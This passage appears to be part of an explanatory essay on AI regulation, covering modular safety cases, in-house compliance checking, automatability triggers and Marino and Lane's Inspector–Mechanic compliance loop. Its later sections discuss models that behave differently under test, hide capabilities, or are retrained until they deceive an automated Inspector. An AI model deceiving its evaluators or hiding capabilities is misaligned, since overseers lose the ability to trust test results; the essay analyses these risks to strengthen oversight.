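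Passing knowledge downstream in this way is still mostly a research proposal. McDermid and colleagues admit that "deviation" is easier to define for a pump, which has one job, than for a model with no fixed purpose. They also say that even an electric car motor is hard to analyse without knowing whether the car will have one motor for each wheel or a single one on the axle. A general model has far more possible uses, too many for engineers to examine by hand.

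### Safety cases

A safety case can link the two kinds of work because it can contain separate arguments about the model and about its use. McDermid and colleagues propose a modular safety case with four parts, which the table applies to the hospital assistant.

| Part of the safety case | What it has to show | Example for the hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethics** | The balance of benefits and risks is justified and acceptable to those affected, including on fairness and privacy | Notes are equally accurate for patients with different accents |
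| **Whole system** | The system controls the hazards where people use it | A nurse checks each dose against the prescription |
| **Model for a specific purpose** | The adapted model does its particular task safely | The model records spoken doses correctly |
| **General-purpose model** | The developer has controlled risks from the model's capabilities | The model refuses to help with a nerve agent |

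The developer could write the last part once, and each company that builds on the model would refer to it and add evidence about its own product. Of all the measures both camps support, this comes closest to serving both purposes, because neither camp has to accept the other's evidence in place of its own. For example, an argument about doses would still be needed even if the argument about nerve agents was good.

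Keeping the parts consistent would take work because, when the model is updated, the developer's evidence may no longer apply and hundreds of hospital products may need new checks. A regulator could require developers to tell their customers what has changed, much as a drug company tells doctors about a new side effect.

The parts also need different regulators to assess them. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency can assess AI that plans a ship's voyage, but it has neither the legal power nor the staff to assess risks outside shipping. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators handle risks that cross industries and advise the specialist regulators, who would report back problems that might affect other industries.

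Existing safety cases for frontier models don't yet do all this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* contrasts them with safety cases in older industries, starting with British nuclear power in 1965, where engineers develop the case from the first design until they retire the system. Frontier developers mostly argue at release that they tested the model and found nothing unacceptable. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and testing it by firing birds into it is only one step in the argument that it is safe. The paper warns that a safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves what the company already wanted to do.

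This criticism is especially important for the narrow definition. The 2026 break-ins happened during testing, so a safety case written only for a model's release would have come too late. A late safety case is less dangerous for the hiring program, which can't do much harm before an employer uses it, although bad training data are still easier to fix early.

Experts also disagree about how to challenge a safety case. McDermid and colleagues like the idea of having a red team, whose job is to find flaws, write an opposing "risk case" for the regulator to read alongside the developer's argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which shares an author with their paper, objects that risk cases were originally designed to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. The objection shows that the method has a poor record, but it is also an obvious problem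 if the regulator hears only from the developer.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says developers still lack a way to apply their criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. It also notes that developers are unsure what downstream effects a release will have. A hospital regulator can at least compare the assistant's error rate with that of human typists, but no comparable figure exists for a model that might evade human control.

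### Who does the checking inside companies

In many companies that use AI, in-house lawyers, data protection officers and compliance staff assess its risks. Most of them came to AI from privacy law. They are trained to identify what a system is for and put it in the right legal category, which prepares them well for the EU AI Act's rules on uses. Some take "AI safety" to mean a security test done before employees may use ChatGPT. At AI governance conferences, they may share a panel with policy researchers who discuss dangerous capabilities that none of these legal categories covers, and the two groups can find each other hard to follow.

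How people define safety affects what they check. For the hospital assistant, a data protection officer will ask where the recordings go, who can read them, and whether the product counts as high-risk, but probably won't ask whether the model behaves differently during tests. A frontier safety researcher would ask that, but might not notice that the hospital keeps recordings of patients for ten years without a good reason.

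For an ordinary hospital, the data protection officer's questions will probably prevent more harm. The hospital cannot test for deception itself and has to rely on the model's developer. But its staff should know enough to ask the developer who tested the model, what changed in the last update, and what the assistant can do without permission. A law that only requires companies to "assess the risks" lets whoever receives the form choose which risks to assess. Legislators who want both kinds of check need to name them in the law, and companies need to train the people who will do them.

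### Can AI do the compliance work?

O'Keefe and Frazier generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, but in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* they both argue that AI progress will make many compliance tasks much cheaper. AI systems could attack other models to find weaknesses, run evaluations, watch for incidents, write reports and answer regulators' questions. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that software can't guard a data centre, replace tests that need human participants, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait.

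They also propose "automatability triggers", under which a law takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Their example is a ban on exporting certain models without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computation to train and that make an amateur at least 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of engineering one. The ban would start a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found a tool that could identify such models for at most $10,000 each. The tool would have to miss no more than 1% of dangerous models and wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless ones.

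The same error rate has very different consequences for the two purposes. If a tool misses one of 100 biased hiring programs, regulators can still correct the other 99, which would be a great improvement on current enforcement. If it has the same 1% chance of missing each of 100 models that could help make a pathogen, and its errors are independent, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing at least one, which may be enough for a disaster. If its errors aren't independent, it might miss a whole family of similar models.

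A trigger also suits a hiring law better than a pathogen law. A spreadsheet can already calculate selection rates, so at least that part of the hiring law could start immediately. For pathogens, the dangerous model might arrive before the tool that can recognise it, when the ban would not yet be in force. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this risk. How much it matters to legislators depends on whether they are more afraid of acting too early or too late, and most supporters of the narrow definition are more afraid of acting too late.

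Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, go further and propose software that would continuously check and repair an AI system. They argue that manual compliance is too expensive, citing an estimate that the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of a system's cost, and that large systems change too fast for people to keep up. Their design has two components, the Inspector and the Mechanic, which work in a loop:

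1. The Inspector examines the system's data, models, documents and logs.
2. If it finds a breach, it tells the Mechanic which rule and which part of the system are involved.
3. The Mechanic tries a repair, such as cleaning the data, retraining the model or correcting a document.
4. The Inspector checks the system again, and the loop continues until it finds no breach.

If the loop never ends, the software may have to pause the system. The Mechanic could belong to the developer and the Inspector to an auditor or regulator, which would provide an outside check. Marino, Lane and colleagues have already built a simpler tool called Compliance Cards. According to the University of Cambridge, it collects information about each model and dataset in a standard form, and an algorithm uses this to predict whether the whole system complies with the EU AI Act.

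Marino and Lane consider a false finding of compliance the most harmful kind of error, because the Mechanic then does nothing and people may get hurt. The Inspector needs complete, current and trustworthy information to avoid this error, but some of it comes from outside suppliers who may be wrong or dishonest. Marino and Lane also concede that researchers have no agreed measure of concepts such as bias, and that compliance may sometimes be a matter of judgment.

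A repair can also satisfy the Inspector without helping anyone. In our hiring example, the Mechanic could pass 37 men instead of 50. This would raise the ratio to 30 ÷ 37 = 0.81, just above four-fifths, but no more women would pass. A person who looked at the numbers would notice this at once, but an Inspector that checked only the ratio would report success.

The same kind of mistake would be harder to notice with a frontier model. If the Mechanic retrains a model until the Inspector stops finding deception, the result may be an honest model or one that deceives the Inspector. Each round makes deception more likely to go unnoticed, because the Mechanic keeps any version that passes. The model should therefore also face tests that the Mechanic has never used.

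Automation can still help both camps. It could spare a small firm like the one in Lyon much of its paperwork, and it could let a frontier developer run 3 million tests instead of 1,000. But it would also spread mistakes. A faulty Inspector could wrongly approve thousands of systems in a day, whereas a careless compliance officer affects one company. If the Inspector, the Mechanic and the system they check all run on the same model, they may also fail together for the same reason.

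Legal protection for companies that use such tools could make these mistakes harder to correct. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a company might benefit from a presumption of compliance if it used an approved tool properly, and that a statute could even treat proper use as conclusive proof of reasonable care. A rejected applicant could still show the court the selection rates to try to rebut a presumption, but conclusive proof would defeat her negligence claim even if the tool was wrong.

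An employer that distrusts its Inspector can have someone recalculate the ratio from the original applications in an afternoon. A frontier developer would need human experts and a separately trained model to repeat the tests. If the model being tested hides a capability from all of them, the developer has no original record to check.
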